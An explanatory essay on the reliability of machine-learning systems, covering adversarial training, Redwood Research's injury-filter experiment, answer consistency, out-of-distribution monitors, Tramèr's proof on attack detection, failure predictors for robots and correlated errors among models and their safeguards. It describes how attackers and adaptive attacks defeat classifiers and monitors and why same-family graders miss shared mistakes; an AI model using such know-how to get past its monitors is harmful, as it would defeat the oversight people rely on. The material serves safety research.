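Researchers have measured the drawbacks of adversarial training most thoroughly on image classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that search for small changes to each picture that make the model misclassify it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on four RobustBench lists with undefended models. The table gives the most robust model on three lists. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

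| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy | Best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so current methods may do better. Part of the gap also comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared only networks of exactly the same design, adversarial training cost 7.9 points of ordinary accuracy on average on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. (A separate figure in the paper, a 20-point gap for the leading CIFAR-100 model, looks like a mistake. It implies an undefended accuracy of 95.34 percent, which is the paper's figure for that design on CIFAR-10.)

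For rare failures, the proportional change in the error rate matters more than the change in accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model makes about 13 times as many ordinary errors as the best undefended one, 6.4 percent against 0.5. If critical failures rose in the same proportion, failures on ordinary inputs in the worked example would go from about 10 to about 127, which is more than the original model's total of 110. Between networks of the same design, ordinary errors on CIFAR-10 roughly triple. Failures on ordinary inputs would then rise to about 30, and the total would still fall to about 40 if failures on hard inputs fell from 100 to 10. Misclassifying a photograph is rarely a critical failure, so an engineer would need to measure how much critical failures on ordinary inputs increase in the system in question.

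Researchers are still trying to reduce how much ordinary accuracy a model loses when it is trained to resist attacks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that beat nine related ones on CIFAR-100, judged by the mean of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. That mean weights the two equally, which suits few real uses. Accuracy under attack matters a lot for a spam filter but little for a hospital whose scans nobody tampers with. Bunzel refuses to combine the two measures because a single score hides the trade-off between them.

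Accuracy under attack can also overstate robustness, since an attack may fail to find a harmful change that exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore reports certified accuracy as well, the share of images for which a checker proves that the network answers correctly under every allowed change. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. The experiments used a seven-layer network and small images, since proofs become much harder for large networks.

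Neither number applies to fog, a dirty lens or an unusual tumour. A model can withstand every change of 4 steps per pixel and still fail on a wet road at night, because images of wet and dry roads differ by far more than that.

### An attempt at near-perfect reliability

In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, tried to use adversarial training to drive a model's failure rate almost to zero. A language model had to continue short stories without ever describing someone getting injured, and such a description served as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Injury was a useful test case because people recognise it easily but can't define it in a formula.

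In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), researchers trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone is injured, and set its threshold very cautiously. They then paid contractors to write passages that fooled it, and added those passages to the training data. Even before this adversarial training, the filtered system let through an injury only about 0.003 percent of the time on ordinary story text. Because the threshold was so cautious, the classifier also rejected some harmless continuations. The paper lists examples that all four versions of the classifier rejected, including one about a cracked mirror.

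After adversarial training, contractors with software to help them could still find passages that fooled the classifier, but each one took them about 26 minutes, up from about 13. The goal had been a system that, as far as its makers could tell, never failed. Redwood Research acknowledged that the project fell short, and later largely abandoned this line of work.

Guard classifiers such as Anthropic's still use the general design. Their makers pair them with other defences and do not expect them to be perfect.

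### Consistency over repeated tries

Language models add another source of variation, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and asked 18 models each question six times.

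From the six tries, they estimated how often a model would be right four times out of four. If c of the six answers are right, the estimate is the number of ways to choose four right answers divided by the number of ways to choose any four:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

A question scores 1 with six right answers and 5/15 with five, so one wrong answer lowers its score by two thirds. The strictest measure requires four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, 16 in total.

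| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in 4 | Right 4 times in 4 | All 16 in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Opus trails Astra by less than 7 points on a single try and by more than 29 on the strictest measure. Opus declined to answer 1.6 percent of the time and Astra never did, which accounts for a little of this.

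Astra got all 16 tries right in 92.4 percent of families because its errors cluster on a few questions. If its errors were random, with a 2.2 percent chance on every try, the figure would be only about 70 percent. Astra gets those few questions wrong nearly every time, so three more tries raise its score by only 0.1 points, whereas Flash-Lite gains 15 points from extra tries. Averaged over the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strictest measure comes from questions that a model always gets wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes gets wrong.

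These percentages are not everyday failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. A single human rater, working without tools, got 90.8 percent of the first questions in each family right, fewer than the best models did. The raters answered only once, so nobody knows how people would score on the strictest measure.

AI agents are less consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes tests in which 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, attempted each task five times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its tries at a task, its consistency on that task is:

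(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36 for consistency. All 15 models had low consistency, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever possible. Small differences in rounding and server load can still change what an agent does. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail on purpose, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

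An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1 on this formula, so consistency is valuable only if the agent also succeeds. The researchers left safety violations, such as wrong refunds, out of their overall reliability score. They reasoned that an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would look fine on average.

Tests of question answering also suggest that consistent answers can be wrong. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a model "sure" of an answer if it gives the same one at least nine times in ten, and notes that a sure answer can be wrong. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on a method for organising software teams. Each model's total score varied by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs, but the same kinds of mistakes kept recurring.

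### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with a formula. Suppose a model estimates a quantity whose true value is y, and its estimate f varies from try to try. Then:

E[(f − y)²] = (E[f] − y)² + Var(f)

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average estimate is from the truth. The second is the variance of the estimates around their own average. This variance is across repeated tries on one input, whereas performance variance is across all the inputs a system receives.

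A car's model might estimate the distance to a pedestrian 20 metres away as 23 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. Its mean squared error would be 3² + 4² = 25. Averaging 16 independent estimates would reduce the variance from 16 to 1 and the mean squared error from 25 to 10. Averaging more estimates could not reduce the mean squared error below 9, because the model would still overestimate the distance by 3 metres on average.

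Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, confirmed this pattern in a language model. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a difficult science test, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias did not change. An ensemble of separately trained models works similarly, though it removes less variance if the models make the same mistakes.

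How much averaging helps therefore depends on which kind of error causes the failures. The hypothetical model fails on 1 percent of its 10,000 hard inputs, which could mean two very different things. Suppose first that every hard input has a 1 percent chance of failure on each try. Taking the majority of three independent tries would then require two failures out of three, which happens about 3 times in 10,000:

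3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Suppose a model has an independent 1% chance of failing on each of 10,000 hard inputs. Taking the majority vote of three runs would reduce the expected number of failures from 100 to about 3. If the model instead always failed on the same 100 inputs and never on the other 9,900, the majority vote would still fail 100 times. If the failures were split evenly between these two kinds, as the shortfall in *Humanity's First Exam* roughly was, about 51 would remain.

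Voting can also make answers worse while making them more consistent. If a model is wrong on 60 percent of its tries at one question, the majority of five tries is wrong 68 percent of the time.

Reasoning longer before answering also helps with some tasks more than others. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason at length instead of briefly, its score on the strictest measure rose from 55 to 98 percent for mathematical and rule-following questions, where it could catch its own mistakes. The score rose only from 67 to 70 percent on questions about what a picture shows, since a model that misreads a picture can still be wrong after reasoning about it for a long time.

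Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, so averaging ought to help most on long tasks. But an agent that sends a payment or deletes a file can't do it five times and keep the most common result. It can vote on a plan before acting, which removes some of the variance, but it can't vote on what happens after it starts to act.

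### When someone chooses the inputs

The calculations so far assume that no one chose the inputs to make the system fail. An attacker can add a second cluster of scores to the distribution, far below the first. The steadier system from the beginning has a mean score of 85, a standard deviation of 5 and, without attackers, about 0.3 failures per million inputs. Suppose attackers supply one input in 10,000, and the system scores around 20 on each of them.

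| | Without attackers | With attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 84.99 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 5.04 |
| Failures per million predicted by the bell curve | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Actual failures per million | 0.3 | about 100 |

An engineer who tracked only the mean and standard deviation would see almost no change while failures became more than 300 times as common. The engineer could detect the new cluster using conditional value at risk if α were small enough and the test data contained attacks.

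Low variance can even help an attacker. An attacker who finds a harmful input for a model that answers consistently can reuse it and share it with others, whereas the same input may not work twice on a model whose answers vary. Adversarial training makes such inputs harder to find, but mainly for the kinds of change that engineers included in the training. Even then, the most robust ImageNet model on Bunzel's list gets 21 percent of ordinary pictures wrong and 38 percent under attack, so an attacker can turn about one picture in six from right to wrong.

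## Whether a monitor can recognise the inputs a model will fail on

A failsafe needs a monitor that can recognise a dangerous input as it arrives and stop it before the model acts on it. A narrower operating range needs simpler recognition, such as detecting that fog has come down or that a self-driving car has left the freeway. The other two strategies don't require recognising dangerous inputs as they arrive, because engineers repair an interpretable model, or train an opaque one to perform more steadily, before anyone relies on it.

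Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues write in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that an ideal monitor would hold back every wrong answer and no right ones. They measure how close a real monitor comes by the share of wrong answers it holds back and the share of held-back answers that were wrong. The monitor in the worked example holds back 82 percent of critical failures, but only 0.3 percent of the answers it holds back are critical failures, because it reacts to hard inputs in general.

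A better monitor needs a signal that correlates more closely with failure. Researchers have mostly tried the model's own confidence, disagreement among several models, the input's distance from the training data, and a second model trained to predict failures.

### The model's own confidence

A classifier usually gives each label a probability, and its confidence is the largest of these. A monitor can use this number with almost no extra computation. Confidence predicts errors well where the training data contain many similar cases with different labels, because the model can learn how often each label is right. In the Dutch mammography simulation, the model did much better on the examinations where its confidence was high.

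A model's confidence is lowest near the decision boundary, where its answer changes, and rises with distance from the boundary. Varshney and Alemzadeh call this distance "fairly meaningless" in regions with few or no training examples, where the learning method's assumptions may determine the boundary. They recommend sending any input with a rare combination of features to a person, if there is time.

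Suppose a model judges tumours only by their width and gives this probability that one is dangerous:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (width in mm − 20)))

The model is 73 percent confident at a width of 22 mm and 99.9999998 percent confident at 60 mm. If the training data contained nothing wider than 40 mm, no example supports the model's confidence at 60 mm, and the shape might be a fold of skin. A monitor that refers only low-confidence cases would not refer this one.

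Large image classifiers have the same weakness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 of them on kinds of image absent from their training data. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of novel ones. Confidence can also be low for harmless reasons. A familiar photograph that shows both a desk and a lamp has two reasonable labels, so the model divides the probability between them. Monitors based on confidence were only slightly better than guessing at telling such photographs from novel ones.

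### Disagreement among models

Several models trained on the same task tend to agree where they had plenty of data and may differ elsewhere. Disagreement therefore provides information that one model's confidence cannot. If two models each give a picture a 50 percent chance of showing a cat and 50 percent of showing a dog, they agree that it is ambiguous. If one is 99 percent sure of a cat and the other 99 percent sure of a dog, their average is still 50 percent. Statisticians separate the two cases with entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

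entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The left side is 1 bit in both cases. Disagreement is 0 in the first and about 0.92 bits in the second.

Disagreement between models is most useful as a signal when data are scarce. With more data, the models that fit the data become more alike, so they may also agree more on novel inputs. In Li and colleagues' test of a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, disagreement became worse at revealing novel images as the training set grew. The test varied only the last layer of one network, so separately trained networks might keep more of their differences. Even those can give the same wrong answer if they share a flaw.

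### Distance from the training data

Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring distance, because moving a camera slightly changes nearly all of them. Monitors usually compare features instead, the numbers a network computes just before it chooses a label. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features for input x, and μ_c is the average list for class c. The matrix Σ describes how much familiar inputs vary in each direction, so a difference counts for more in a direction where they vary little.

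The method works if the novel input differs from familiar ones in a feature the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, and the distance measure gave a random dog image a higher alarm score than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

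Choosing the most useful features in advance raised scores by more than 10 percentage points on average in tests on larger networks. But the best features for detecting one kind of novelty were often bad for another, and a monitor's designer doesn't know which kind it will face. Detection improved only slowly as networks got larger. Even with the largest network tested, a simple classifier trained on both familiar and novel images could not fully separate them.

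Adding an "anything else" category to training has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters or mice.

Combining signals sometimes helps. LLNL, a US national laboratory, warns that low uncertainty may not mean low risk. Its PAGER method, for models that predict quantities, adds a second score that reveals inconsistencies with the training data, and the combination did better than uncertainty alone on standard tests. The laboratory is starting to use PAGER in physics simulations, where a fast learned model replaces some of the calculations. When PAGER flags a time step, the program can run the original physics code instead. Li and colleagues found no consistent gain from combining confidence with distance in image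 classifiers.

Novelty is also an imperfect sign that a model will fail. A model may read scans from a new hospital accurately, in which case a monitor that stops all of them wastes the radiologists' time. The model may also fail on a familiar kind of input, as the pneumonia model would have done with asthma patients.

### Range detectors and novelty detectors

The National Academies committee wants safety-critical systems to have two kinds of detector. A range detector checks whether the system is inside its operating range. Each learned component would also have its own novelty detector, which checks whether an input is too new for that component to process reliably.

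A range detector is only as reliable as its sensors. If a car uses a camera and a learned model to recognise fog, it may keep driving when the model misses the fog.

Novelty detectors have a further problem because deep networks are what the committee calls "lazy", meaning that they learn to represent only what their training task requires. A network trained to tell cars from lorries may never have learned to represent which way up a vehicle is, so an overturned lorry could produce nearly the same features as an upright one. Training on more varied data makes such gaps less likely, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter.

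The committee considers range detectors easier to test than novelty detectors. Engineers can list the ways a car might leave its range, collect examples of each, and have independent teams do the same. Novel inputs are harder to collect for testing, because engineers who have examples will usually want to train on them, which makes them no longer novel. Testers can instead hold back some known kinds of novelty and measure how many the detector catches.

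Both tests assume that the collected examples vary in all the important ways that later ones will. According to the National Academies, nobody can check this assumption before deployment. A detector that catches 99 percent of the novel examples held back for testing may catch far fewer of those that occur on the road.

A system can sometimes make up for weak recognition by gathering more information. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the committee suggests that it slow down and approach until its cameras can see more. But a model that reads a single X-ray can't get a closer view.

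### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

These difficulties could be faults of today's methods, so theorists have asked whether any method could avoid them. In the set-up of Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a detector trains only on familiar examples. In use, a share α of its inputs comes from a novel distribution. The error of a rule h is then:

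R(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h)

R_in is the error on familiar inputs, and R_out is the error from accepting novel ones. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any available rule can reach for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible for any non-trivial family of rules if the two distributions can overlap. For example, a blurred photograph might show a dog, which the training examples include, or a wolf, which they don't. The best rule accepts such photographs if wolves are rare and rejects them if wolves are common, but the training examples contain no information about how often wolves will appear.

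Detection can be impossible even when the distributions never overlap. The proof assumes that the rules have limited capacity, as neural networks of a fixed size do, and that a rule can accept infinitely many inputs. For standard fully connected networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, with about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. But the network must also be large enough, and with a single familiar class the available rules must include almost every possible one, so the result helps little in practice.

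The positive results require novel inputs to be clearly different from familiar ones. If they are always at least some fixed distance away, and all inputs stay within a bounded range, a detector that measures distance to the nearest training examples can succeed. Telling handwritten digits from photographs of textures is this kind of task. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distributions. Even then, it was not enough that the familiar and novel distributions didn't overlap. Detection became possible if they were also separated by a minimum distance, or if one of them also had a smooth density.

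*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the team's impossibility results to the ranking score that most experiments report, and concludes that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A detector could still be useful for a particular job. The theorems are about achieving nearly optimal performance against every novelty in a very large class, whereas an engineer may only need to recognise snow or a dirty lens. They also don't establish how well a monitor can predict failures on familiar inputs, because they cover only novel ones.

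### Detecting attacks and resisting them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if a detector can handle attacks that change an input by up to a given small amount, then a classifier can be built that handles changes up to half as large, if computing time doesn't matter. This limits how far detection can be easier than correct classification. Many engineers hope that detecting a failure is easier than preventing it, just as checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it.

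Call a detector robust on a picture at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects the picture. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the picture. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 for a picture it accepts, and return the label of that one.

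An attacker has moved the original picture by at most ε/2, so the original is inside the search area. The detector accepts the original, so the search always finds something. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts a picture with a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is right.

The proof holds for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. But the search it requires would take far too long with a large neural network, so the theorem leaves open whether practical detectors are easier to build than practical classifiers. Tramèr doubts that they are much easier, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power, and his construction needs no extra training data.

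He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector supposedly achieved 75 percent accuracy against changes of size 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75 percent accuracy at size 1.45, when the best classifier then available reached 30 percent. The most likely explanation is that most of the designers had tested their detectors against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

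A team that can't make a model robust to small attacks should therefore not expect a detector that sees the same input to solve the problem. The theorem is less relevant to failures that nobody causes on purpose. Fog, for example, changes a picture by much more than ε, and no attacker is searching for the conditions most likely to make the model fail.

### Predicting failures in robots

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from monitors trained on examples of failure. They check for failures in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed at 80 to 90 percent of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

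The researchers noticed that when one of these models was failing, its internal features often moved into the same region, whatever the task. They used recorded successes and failures to train a small network that turns these features into a failure score, then compared this method with other signals. The table shows how well the best method of each kind did on unfamiliar tasks, averaged over up to four combinations of model and simulator. On the table's scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

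| Signal | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (two combinations only) | 56 | 62 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 71 | 71 |
| Distance from recorded attempts | 81 | 74 |
| Learned failure predictor | 81 | 78 |

The second row measures disagreement among samples from one model, not among separate models. The learned predictor's lead is modest, and in two of the four combinations another method beat it on unfamiliar tasks. Distance did as well as the predictor on familiar tasks, but its performance dropped more on unfamiliar ones.

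### Conformal calibration

A failure score is useful only with a threshold for raising the alarm. Conformal calibration sets one without assuming a bell curve or any other shape for the scores. In its simplest form, engineers record 99 successful attempts, note the highest failure score in each, and sort the 99 numbers. To limit false alarms to 10 percent, they put the threshold at the 90th number from the bottom. The highest score of the next successful attempt is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places before, between or after the sorted numbers. Only 10 of those places are above the threshold. For n attempts and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is number

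k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

in the sorted list. SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the attempt, since scores normally rise and fall as a task proceeds.

The "equally likely" step assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new attempts is equally probable. This holds if all the attempts come from the same tasks under the same conditions, but not if the robot calibrates on stacking bowls and then has to open a drawer. The 10 percent false-alarm rate is also an average over all successful attempts, so false alarms could be much more common in dim light than in good light.

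A guarantee calibrated on successful attempts limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm meets it. Two later systems, *FailureSpot* (2026) and *SAFECAST* (2026), also calibrate on successful attempts.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) calibrated their monitor on both successes and failures, which let them limit missed failures as well as false alarms. Their method looks for a threshold that, with 90 percent confidence, keeps false alarms below one limit and the share of failures caught at or before the moment of failure above another. If it can't find one, it reports that the monitor cannot meet both limits. They trained the predictor only on what preceded each failure, because the features recorded after a robot has dropped a bowl, for example, reveal little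 about what led to the drop.

The method did not certify a threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets. On familiar tasks, both guarantees held in every certified experiment. On unfamiliar tasks, where exchangeability fails, the false-alarm limit was met in 40 to 86 percent of certified experiments and the early-detection target in 57 to 90 percent. A simpler conformal method always produced a threshold, but met its false-alarm limit in at most 21 percent of experiments on unfamiliar tasks.

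A monitor may meet a target only because the target is easy, so the next table gives the average share of failures that the monitor caught in time, over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A monitor that picked attempts at random from the start would score 20 percent.

| What was unfamiliar | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task (simulated) | 68% | 40% |
| Combination of known elements (simulated) | 67% | 47% |
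| Skill (simulated) | 68% | 39% |
| Task (real robot) | 48% | 26% |

The monitor can therefore foresee some failures in new situations, but on the real robot it did only slightly better than chance. These figures also depend on another AI model, Google's Gemini, which marked when each failure occurred in the videos. In demonstrations, an alarm gave the system time to act. In one, a robot was about to miss a mushroom and hit the table, but it paused, moved towards the mushroom and picked it up. Podolinsky and colleagues did not measure how often such corrections succeed.

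### When failures are rare

Robots in these experiments fail often, which makes their monitors look more precise than they would be for a model that seldom fails. If π is the share of attempts that fail, β the share of failures that the monitor catches and α its false-alarm rate, then:

P(failure | alarm) = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Podolinsky and colleagues could guarantee that 58 to 71 percent of alarms, depending on the targets, came from attempts that would fail. The hypothetical model from the first section fails on about 110 inputs in a million. If a monitor caught 80 percent of those failures and raised false alarms on 10 percent of safe inputs, only about 1 alarm in 1,100 would come before a failure, and the fallback would have to handle 100,000 inputs in every million.

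When failures are rare, it also takes longer to measure how many a monitor misses. To show with 90 percent confidence that it catches at least 90 percent of failures, engineers would need to see it catch 22 in a row, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. The hypothetical model would need about 200,000 inputs to produce 22 failures. If engineers could identify hard inputs in advance and test only those, they would need about 2,200, but the result would apply only to the kinds of hard input they knew how to find.

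## Whether the model and its safeguards fail on the same inputs

A monitor or fallback that is right nearly every time still helps little if its few mistakes come on the inputs that defeat the model. Leech and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that has two stop-sign detectors. Each detects 99.9 percent of signs, and the car stops if either one detects a sign. If the detectors fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the car misses a sign with probability:

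0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The pair would then miss one sign in a million and be 99.9999 percent reliable. But failures in machine perception generally correlate, as Leech and colleagues point out, and the correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose the second detector also misses a tenth of the signs that the first one misses, perhaps because branches cover them. The car then misses 0.001 × 0.1 of all signs, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many as if the detectors failed independently. Eliminating the misses that the detectors don't share wouldn't lower this rate.

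Testing each detector separately can't show whether they miss the same signs, because each misses 1 sign in 1,000 either way. Engineers have to count the signs that both miss. If that happens for 1 sign in 10,000, they would need to test about 100,000 signs to see ten cases. For software that must fail far less often, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent.

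### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. A computer would run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been tested on several million.

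Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others forgot one of the ways three points can be arranged when checking whether they lie on a line. Students at both universities made these mistakes, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Compilers and tests may also catch random slips more easily than common misconceptions, which would leave finished software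 with a larger proportion of shared faults.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that a system built from several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that using several versions is useless.

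Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

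Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three, even though a smaller circle can often contain them. If the points lie nearly in a line, for example, the circle through them is far larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several of the tools.

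Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three deciding by majority. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because one bad program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without that program, the average would have been about 173. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but the worst group failed only 419 times, because two programs can outvote a bad third unless one of them makes the same mistake.

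Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the possible benefit of majority voting remains when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share was less than 30 percent. Switching models made much more difference than switching programming languages or rewording the prompt.

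### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

Two systems can fail together without sharing a single flaw. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the formula that earlier researchers derived for this:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the two systems' overall failure probabilities. θ_A is the probability that a system developed like A fails on a particular input, so it is higher for harder inputs. The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

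The hypothetical model from the first section fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs and 1 in 100 hard ones. Suppose engineers build a second model with the same failure rates, and that the two fail independently within each kind of input. Among 10,000 hard inputs, they would be expected to fail together once:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

Joint failures on the 990,000 ordinary inputs are too rare to change the total much. An engineer who multiplied the two overall failure rates would expect only 0.012 joint failures in a million inputs, about one-eightieth of the correct number.

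A model and its safeguard are also more likely to fail on the same inputs if they share training data or methods. Two models trained on the pneumonia records would probably both have learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. A single event can also make inputs harder for the model and overload its fallback, as when the San Francisco blackout caused a surge of requests to Waymo's remote workers.

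### Mistakes that AI models share

Leech and colleagues cite research in which image classifiers with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, misclassified the same adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a classifier. A second classifier may therefore give little protection against an attacker who has found a picture that fools the first.

Language models share many mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected from random choices. Some of the difference must come from tempting wrong options that would also mislead people, but pairs of models from the same company matched more often than other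 pairs. So did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing two mediocre models with two good ones may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

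*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is rough because those forecasters answered different questions from the models.

These results suggest a risk in using one language model to check another. Kim and colleagues had a strong model grade weaker ones by comparing their answers with its own. It scored them too high because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Scores were often most inflated for models from the grader's own company.

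A fallback that shares the model's weaknesses can undo most of a failsafe's benefit. In the worked example, the failsafe cut failures from about 110 to 23. The monitor diverted about 90 inputs on which the model would have failed, and the fallback failed on only 1 in 10,000 of the inputs it received. In the next table, the fallback's failure rate varies for those 90 inputs and stays at 1 in 10,000 for the other diverted inputs.

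| Fallback's failure rate on the 90 inputs | Total failures per million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 23 |
| 1 in 10 | about 32 |
| 1 in 2 | about 68 |
| Every one | about 113 |

In the last row, the system fails slightly more often than the model would without a failsafe. A test of the fallback on a few thousand typical inputs would probably include none of the 90, so we could not use its results to determine which row applies.

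### A safeguard simple enough to be perfect

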